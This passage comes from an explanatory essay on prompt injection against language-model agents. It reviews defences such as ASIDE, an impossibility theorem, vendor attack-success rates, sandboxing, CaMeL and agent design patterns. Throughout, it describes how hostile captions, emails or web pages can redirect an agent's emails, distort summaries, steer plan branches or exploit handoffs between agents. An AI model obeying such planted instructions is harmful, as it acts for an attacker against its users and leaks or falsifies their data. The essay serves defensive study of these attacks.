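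The StruQ and SecAlign results did not settle whether the fault can be repaired. StruQ and a later version of SecAlign were among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, and most of the 12 failed against adaptive attacks. Like a parameterised query, StruQ keeps the prompt and the data separate on input, but the language model still processes both and has only been trained to favour the prompt.

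### ASIDE marks data inside the network

A model first turns every token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In a standard model, the word "send" gets the same embedding in the developer's instructions as in a stranger's email, so any difference in how the model treats the two has to come from the surrounding text and the token's position. Pant and colleagues compared a collection of system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that, depending on the model, 62% to 82% of the tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the messages.

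ASIDE (Zverev and colleagues, 2025) changes this first step by rotating the embedding of each data token by 90 degrees, so "send" in an email enters the network as a different list of numbers from "send" in an instruction. The software that assembles the context window determines which tokens to rotate, so an attacker can't cause or cancel the rotation by choosing different words.

ASIDE adds no new parameters, though developers have to train a model to work with it. Zverev and colleagues reported that models with ASIDE separated instructions from data much better than the same models without it, and did their ordinary work just as well. The ASIDE models also resisted injections better, even though they had not been trained against attacks. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that no model they tested separated instructions from data well, and that careful prompting and further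 training did little to help.

ASIDE seems to fall short of the separation that Pant and colleagues consider necessary, judging by their own reasoning, although they describe it as an early example. They argue that even knowing exactly where each token came from would not be enough, because untrusted text still enters the calculation that produces the model's decisions. ASIDE gives the network a label that an attacker cannot forge, but the network must still learn what to do with it. Ye and colleagues found that models relied more on the style of a passage than on its label. A stronger label might make models rely on it more, but would not guarantee that they do.

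### The inseparability theorem

In June 2026, Pant and colleagues published a theorem about what any defence inside a standard model can guarantee. The first of the proof's three parts establishes a limit on distinguishing trusted text from untrusted text.

Suppose a detector sees only the numbers by which a model represents a piece of text, and has to decide whether the text is trusted. Half of the pieces are trusted and half are not. The total variation distance, TV, measures how far the two groups differ. It is 0 if both groups produce the same numbers equally often, and 1 if no numbers ever appear in both. The lowest error rate that any detector can achieve is

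P* = ½(1 − TV)

If the total variation distance (TV) between trusted and untrusted text is 0.98, the lowest possible error is ½ × 0.02, or 1%. In the simplest case, 98% of the pieces in each group look like nothing in the other group, so a good detector gets all of these right. The remaining 2% of each group look exactly alike, so the detector can only guess and will be wrong about half of them. It would therefore mislabel 1% of all pieces, or about 100 in 10,000.

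Some of those mistakes would be harmless, such as treating a developer's sentence as untrusted or mislabelling an innocent line in an email. But an attacker will deliberately look for text in the overlap. Pant and colleagues therefore give a second version of the formula, which replaces TV with the smallest distance that an attacker can reach with a given amount of text and computing power. They expect, but don't prove, that this distance shrinks as the attacker's resources grow, which would bring the detector closer to random guessing.

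The second part of the proof shows that untrusted text can affect the model's decisions. When a model chooses its next token, attention gives some weight to every part of the context it uses, including the document. A model that gave the document no weight could not answer questions about it.

The third part concerns training, which covers only a finite number of the countless forms a request can take, such as a paraphrase, a translation or a coded string. Good behaviour on those forms does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared network can guarantee what they call semantic-faithful control. A model with this property would make the same decision about refusing a request, using a tool or saving a memory for any two untrusted texts with the same meaning, however differently they are written.

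#### What the theorem assumes

The result applies to models with three features. Trusted and untrusted text pass through the same network, nothing in the design permanently marks or separates them, and the network itself decides whether to use a tool or refuse. Pant and colleagues exempt three kinds of design that lack one of these features:

- models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks, with a restricted connection between them
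- models in which untrusted text is structurally unable to influence the part of the network that makes decisions
- systems in which a program outside the model decides whether an action may go ahead

The formula is a standard result in statistics, but it may not apply here. The two groups certainly overlap for single tokens, because the word "the" has the same embedding everywhere. Pant and colleagues assume that the groups also overlap for whole passages, after the network has mixed in their context.

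They support this with measurements from a small Llama model. Using 300 texts of each kind, they calculated a different measure of distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, at five depths in the network. It rose from 0.61 at the start to 0.91 at the second depth measured and fell to 0.76 by the last layer, which they interpret as substantial overlap throughout. But two groups can have a small maximum mean discrepancy without sharing a single point, so the figures cannot be put into the formula and do not show that TV is below 1. The two sets of texts also differed in subject and style, since one came from system prompts and the other from people chatting.

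Semantic-faithful control also differs somewhat from resistance to prompt injection. An assistant that forwarded the fraudulent invoice however the hidden request was worded would have semantic-faithful control, because its decisions would depend only on meaning, but the attacker would succeed every time. A model could also lack it because it handles two wordings of a harmless request differently. The paper treats its theorem as proof that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible, but that conclusion needs a further argument about how attackers would use the inconsistency.

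Pant and colleagues also make an unjustified inference in the last step of the proof. They reason that because training cannot guarantee the right decision on an unseen wording, the model gets that wording wrong, but it might get it right. Their stated conclusion, that there is no guarantee, does not need this inference.

A fuzzer can try only some of the files an attacker might write, just as tests of a language model can cover only some of the possible prompts. But a programmer can read the media player's parser, see that it fails to check a length, and add a check that covers every possible file. Nobody can yet do the equivalent with a trained network, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training.

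Pant and colleagues say their result rules out a perfect defence within a standard model but does not set a minimum for how often attacks must succeed. In their small experiment, for example, two models refused all five kinds of attack, although the injected text still changed the length and phrasing of their answers.

A perfect boundary would not solve the whole problem either. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund example, an assistant that could identify with certainty which words came from the email would still have to judge whether they were true.

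### How often injections work on current models

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, the automated attacker that found the self-copying injections. The company trained GPT-Red by having it compete against other models and rewarding it for successful attacks, and it trains its main models to resist the attacks GPT-Red produces. In one comparison, GPT-Red and human testers attacked GPT-5.1 through retrieved content. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%, so GPT-Red is a harder test than most human testers would provide.

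In August 2026, GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. A month later, the rate against GPT-6 Astra was 0.21%, about one-eighteenth as high. OpenAI has retired two older tests because its recent models almost always passed them.

OpenAI's cheaper models improved less. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article by 鲍 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the October results for GPT-6 Sol and for GPT-6 Luna, the free model. Luna scored 4.2%, worse than its predecessor's 2.94% in August, although OpenAI may have changed the test in the meantime. Free users may therefore have gained little from the progress in OpenAI's top models.

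| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect injection | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect injection | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect injection | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-Red, indirect injection | 4.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks | 0.41% |

The last two rows come from Anthropic's tests, in which an attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, took the figures from the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic also reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside test of prompt injection by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. None of these figures covers Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2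 Astra, whose system cards came out in November 2026.

The two companies' numbers do not show whose model is safer, because the attackers, tasks and ways of counting all differ. Meta releases its models' weights, and its published figures measure a separate set of filters more than the model behind them. The filters reduced successful attacks on the AgentDojo tasks from 17.6% to 1.75%, according to the technology news site VentureBeat.

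OpenAI used GPT-Red in both training and testing, which is another reason for caution. A model may learn to resist only the kinds of attack that GPT-Red generates, just as the classifiers in Liu's study learned the form of their training data. In its jailbreaking tests, OpenAI took half of the attacks from a system it had not used in training. GPT-6 Astra still did well, which suggests that at least some of the resistance carries over to attacks from other systems.

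Results also vary with what the model is doing. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards, VentureBeat reported. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. Four months later, about 31% of attacks still succeeded against a browser agent running on Opus 4.8 before its safeguards were applied.

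The success rate rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% with up to 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight would be enough to reach 79% (1 − 0.822⁸). The slower rise suggests that some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist nearly every attempt. An attacker can look for the easy scenarios and ignore the rest, so an average success rate hides the ones that matter most.

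At a success rate of 0.21% per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 330 emails, if the attempts were independent. A fraudster can send that many in minutes, and doesn't need to send them all to the same company. But most attackers are less skilled than GPT-Red, and TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in a test, not the chance of a breach in real use.

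Willison (2026), who had been pessimistic about prompt injection since 2022, acknowledged in June that the laboratories' training seemed to have made these attacks much harder. He was discussing an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 that had revealed no secrets in 6,000 attempts to extract them. Even if those attempts were a fair sample of all possible attacks, 6,000 failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 1 in 2,000, and the next attacker may try something the earlier ones didn't think of. Willison still advises against deploying any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

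## Whether limiting the reader's powers is enough

Containment limits what a program or model can do once hostile content has influenced it. It can work even if no scanner recognises the content and nobody has fixed the fault, so people who disagree about the nature of prompt injection, such as David C and OpenAI, often recommend it.

### What a sandbox would have changed in 2017

A script in a Popcorn Time caption could start programs because the part of the player that displayed captions had access to the whole computer. A sandbox would have removed that access. A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a running program or a separately running part of one.

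Electron's *Process Sandboxing* describes such limits in a framework much like the one Popcorn Time used. A sandboxed page can freely use only processor time and memory. To open a file or start a program, it has to send a request to a more privileged process. In a player built this way, the hostile caption would still have run as a script and could have changed what the viewer saw, but it could have opened the calculator only if the privileged process accepted requests to start programs.

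Electron now sandboxes pages by default, but developers turn the sandbox off when they give a page direct access to files and programs. Electron's *Breach to Barrier* acknowledges that many older applications may still run without the sandbox.

A sandbox would have helped the other players to different degrees. In VLC, an attacker who took over the subtitle code would have been confined to a process with few permissions. In Stremio, the page behind the false banner could not have run commands, though it could still have prompted the viewer for a password. It would have helped Kodi least, because the attack replaced one of Kodi's add-ons. A sandbox that let Kodi update its add-ons might have allowed the replacement too, and would only have limited what the new add-on could do to the rest of the computer.

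### Isolation in current systems

Android 7.0 isolated its media code by splitting it among several processes, a year before Check Point's notice. Previously, a single process handled all media and had permission to use the camera, files and network, so an attacker who took over its media library gained all those permissions (Android Developers Blog, 2016). According to the Android Open Source Project's *Media framework hardening*, the process that parses media files has the fewest privileges. It cannot open a file itself and must get the contents from another process.

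This separation slows playback slightly because the processes have to keep passing data to each other. Google estimated that passing this data took up to half of the processor time spent on AAC, a common audio format, according to Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android 16 even better at streaming music* (2025). Android 16 therefore lets an audio decoder run outside the sandbox if its developers wrote it in a memory-safe language. In April 2025, no decoder on the phone that Android Authority tested used this option.

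VLC's developers are moving in the same direction. VideoLAN's 2025 *Technical Discussions summary* describes a separate process for preparsing as "almost merged" into VLC 4. Preparsing means reading a file before playback to collect details such as its length. By June 2026, the change list in VideoLAN's *synchronize with 3.0.x branch* included the separate process. This does not by itself isolate the code that reads subtitles during playback, and a separate process limits the damage only if it has fewer permissions.

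Linux users can also run a whole player in a sandbox such as Flatpak. Its guide, *Sandbox Permissions*, advises developers to give applications as little access to files as possible, but Flatpak also lets them grant access to nearly the whole disk. The developers of a player that opens films from any folder may well do so.

A media player can do without most of its powers because displaying a caption requires so few. If an attacker took over a well-isolated subtitle reader, the viewer might see the wrong words or have to restart the film.

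### Lowering a model's privileges to the writer's

David C recommends that a language model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, for as long as it is processing that text. A stranger who emails a company cannot search its files or send messages in an employee's name, so a model reading the stranger's email should not be able to either. The rule came out of an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

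Under this limit, the model can take only the actions that both the user and the writer of the text are allowed to take. When the model reads text from several people, each additional writer can remove actions from that set but can't add any. The limit has to last as long as the text stays in the context window, and it has to apply again if the model saves the text and reads it later.

The rule would have prevented EchoLeak, in which Microsoft 365 Copilot read an outsider's email while it had access to an organisation's data. It would also stop an assistant from emailing anyone after reading a subtitle file that a stranger uploaded.

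David C suggests estimating the possible harm by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. Jarmak (2026) similarly argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that the damage depends on what an agent can do, and that a warning in its prompt doesn't remove any of those abilities.

Applied strictly, the rule would prevent an email assistant from doing much of what people want from it. In 2023, Willison had already proposed a way to preserve more of that usefulness by dividing the work between two models, so that the one with the tools never reads the stranger's text.

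### CaMeL plans before it reads

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed this idea into CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a film's captions and email the summary to a colleague, Anna.

1. A privileged model reads the request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The plan is to fetch the captions, have them summarised and send the summary to Anna. The model has not seen any captions at this point.
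2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It fetches the captions and stores them under a name, without showing them to the privileged model.
3. The interpreter passes the captions to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores the summary it writes.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. The summary's tag shows that it came from the captions, while Anna's address is tagged as coming from the user.
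5. Before the email goes out, a short program called a policy examines the recipient, the message and their tags, and allows or denies the action.

If one of the captions contains an instruction to send the summary to somebody else, the quarantined model may follow it as far as it can, by writing another address into the summary. But the interpreter treats the whole summary as the body of the email and still takes the recipient from the plan, so the captions cannot change who receives the message or add a second message.

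The tags also address a different problem, that of private data reaching people who aren't allowed to read it. If the plan also drew on the user's notes from a confidential meeting, the summary's tag would list the people allowed to read those notes, and the policy could block sending the summary to Anna if she was not among them. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, the same word Hardy used for the tokens that would have protected Tymshare's billing file. David C advises developers to log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early failures may reveal the attack.

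Systems like CaMeL fall outside Pant and colleagues' impossibility theorem because a program outside the model determines whether an action goes ahead. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove that, for programs of this kind, changing data the system labels as untrusted cannot change any value it accepts as trusted.

The original CaMeL software does not fully meet this standard. Suppose a plan sets an answer to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a certain word appears in the captions. If the word is missing, the answer stays "no" and keeps its trusted tag, although the captions determined it. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could miss such indirect influence, according to Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*

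### The summary can still be false

Even a perfect interpreter would not guarantee that the summary is true. A hostile caption could lead the quarantined model to say that the son never leaves home, or to add a line asking Anna to open a link. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an assistant emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. A hostile calendar entry can completely rewrite the email's contents, though it cannot change the recipient.

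The policy cannot catch this, because a false summary has the same sources and permitted readers as a true one. Because the email comes from a colleague, Anna may also trust it more than an unknown subtitle file. If her own assistant reads it, any instructions left in the summary reach another model.

If the reader's powers are limited, an attack through a film's subtitles may at worst lead to a confused conversation, but a false summary of a contract or a set of accounts could be all the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues' test of search agents used false evidence, which did not require any tool that a sandbox could remove.

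### Designs for narrower tasks

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current language models. They recommend building agents for particular tasks, so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any consequential action. Their six designs restrict different parts of an agent's work.

| Design | Restriction | What an attacker can still do |
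|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if the user's own request contains hostile text |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its actions before reading any outside text | Change the content of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the hostile document misclassified |
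| Dual model | The model with tools handles outside text only by name, without seeing it | Distort the text stored under that name |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL, before any outside text arrives | Distort the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its final answer | Influence an earlier step, such as a database query |

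"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" applies its designs to ten imagined products, but it argues from the structure of each one and does not measure attacks or usefulness. In one example, an agent searches a folder for invoices and sends them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a hostile file included, but could have done the same by writing a convincing invoice.

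Restricted answers like these also leave much less room for lies. A yes or no can be wrong, but it can't contain a link or a new instruction. A film summary has to be free text, so a user who wants one accepts more risk.

Limiting the list of tools is not always enough either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an agent allowed only to find and move files could still move private documents to a public folder. A developer also has to consider what each tool can act on and where.

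### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They gave five models everyday office, banking and travel tasks, and planted hostile instructions in the data. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
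| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the point where one agent handed work to another. In the film example, suppose a coordinating agent asked a separate email agent to send Anna the summary, and included the summary's text in the request. The email agent would treat the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model would read whatever the hostile caption had put into the summary. The caption could then change the recipient, even though each agent was running CaMeL correctly.

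Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' extension, closes this gap by sending instructions and data between agents separately. Its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The email agent would receive an instruction to send a stored text to Anna, but the text would never reach its planning model.

Both versions made the agents less successful at their tasks. On 112 tasks involving industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without policies on what data could go where, and adding them would probably have blocked some legitimate work.

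For the strongest models, this trade-off looks poor, since few or none of the attacks worked on them anyway. But the attacks did not adapt to the models, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking GPT-5.5's perfect score as proof of general resistance. CaMeL's protection against redirected actions doesn't depend on how persuasive the next attack is. Whether that protection justifies failing one task in every seven or eight depends on what the agent can do. That failure rate would be hard to justify for a tool that looks up recipes, but may be acceptable for an agent that can make payments.

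Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan too early. An ordinary agent that gets an unexpected result can try something else, while a CaMeL agent can only follow the alternatives already in its program. In some cases, one agent asked another for data from specific dates, the second could not find it and returned data for nearby dates, and the first carried on without noticing.

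Early planning is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out alternatives in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appeared. These plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than 4 in CaMeL's plans for simpler office tasks. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unprotected ones.

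Attackers could also exploit these plans. Hostile material on a page could mislead the model that looked at the screen, and so send the agent down a branch the attacker preferred. For example, the agent might click an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. A policy does little to prevent it, because the same click can close a notice or open a malicious site.

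### Approval by the user

A developer can also let the agent propose any action and have the user approve it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this for sensitive actions but warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe ones. Non-experts would struggle to understand some requests, such as operating system commands. An email is fairly easy to check on a computer screen but much harder to check through a voice assistant. Even a careful reader can miss data hidden in invisible characters.

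Asking for approval less often reduces the burden on the user but requires a good rule for when to ask. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reject an exception for messages that stay within the company, because a hostile email could still make the assistant ask a coworker to ignore a security alert.

In the film example, a user asked to approve the email can see at a glance that it is going to Anna, but the plan had already guaranteed that. To check the summary's accuracy, the user would have to read the captions or watch the film, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save. The assistant could cite the captions behind each statement so that the user could check a few, but this would not reveal what the summary had left out.

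### When the text has to decide the action

Suppose the user had asked the assistant to send the summary to whoever translated the subtitles, and the translator's address appeared only in the last caption. The assistant could do this only if its policy accepted an address from the untrusted file, which would let the file's author choose who received the email.

One request that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider is to answer an email with the information its sender wants, using the user's other emails. An agent can plan in advance to read the message, search the inbox, write a reply and send it. But the sender still decides what the agent searches for, and may ask for something confidential. A policy could block any information the sender has not already seen, but the reply is meant to provide such information, so somebody has to judge whether this sender should have it.

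Foerster and colleagues describe a more basic limit for tasks in which the untrusted text specifies the actions. If a user tells an agent to work through a checklist in a shared document, no model can write the full plan before reading the checklist. The developer can restrict the agent to a short menu of actions and let the document determine which ones it takes. An attacker who can edit the document can then choose any action on the menu, so the most harmful one sets the limit on the damage.

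That may be acceptable if the agent can only sort messages into folders. If it can also make payments, the developer can cap the amount. If no such limit would keep the agent useful and the loss tolerable, David C advises that the task "may not be a good use case for LLMs".
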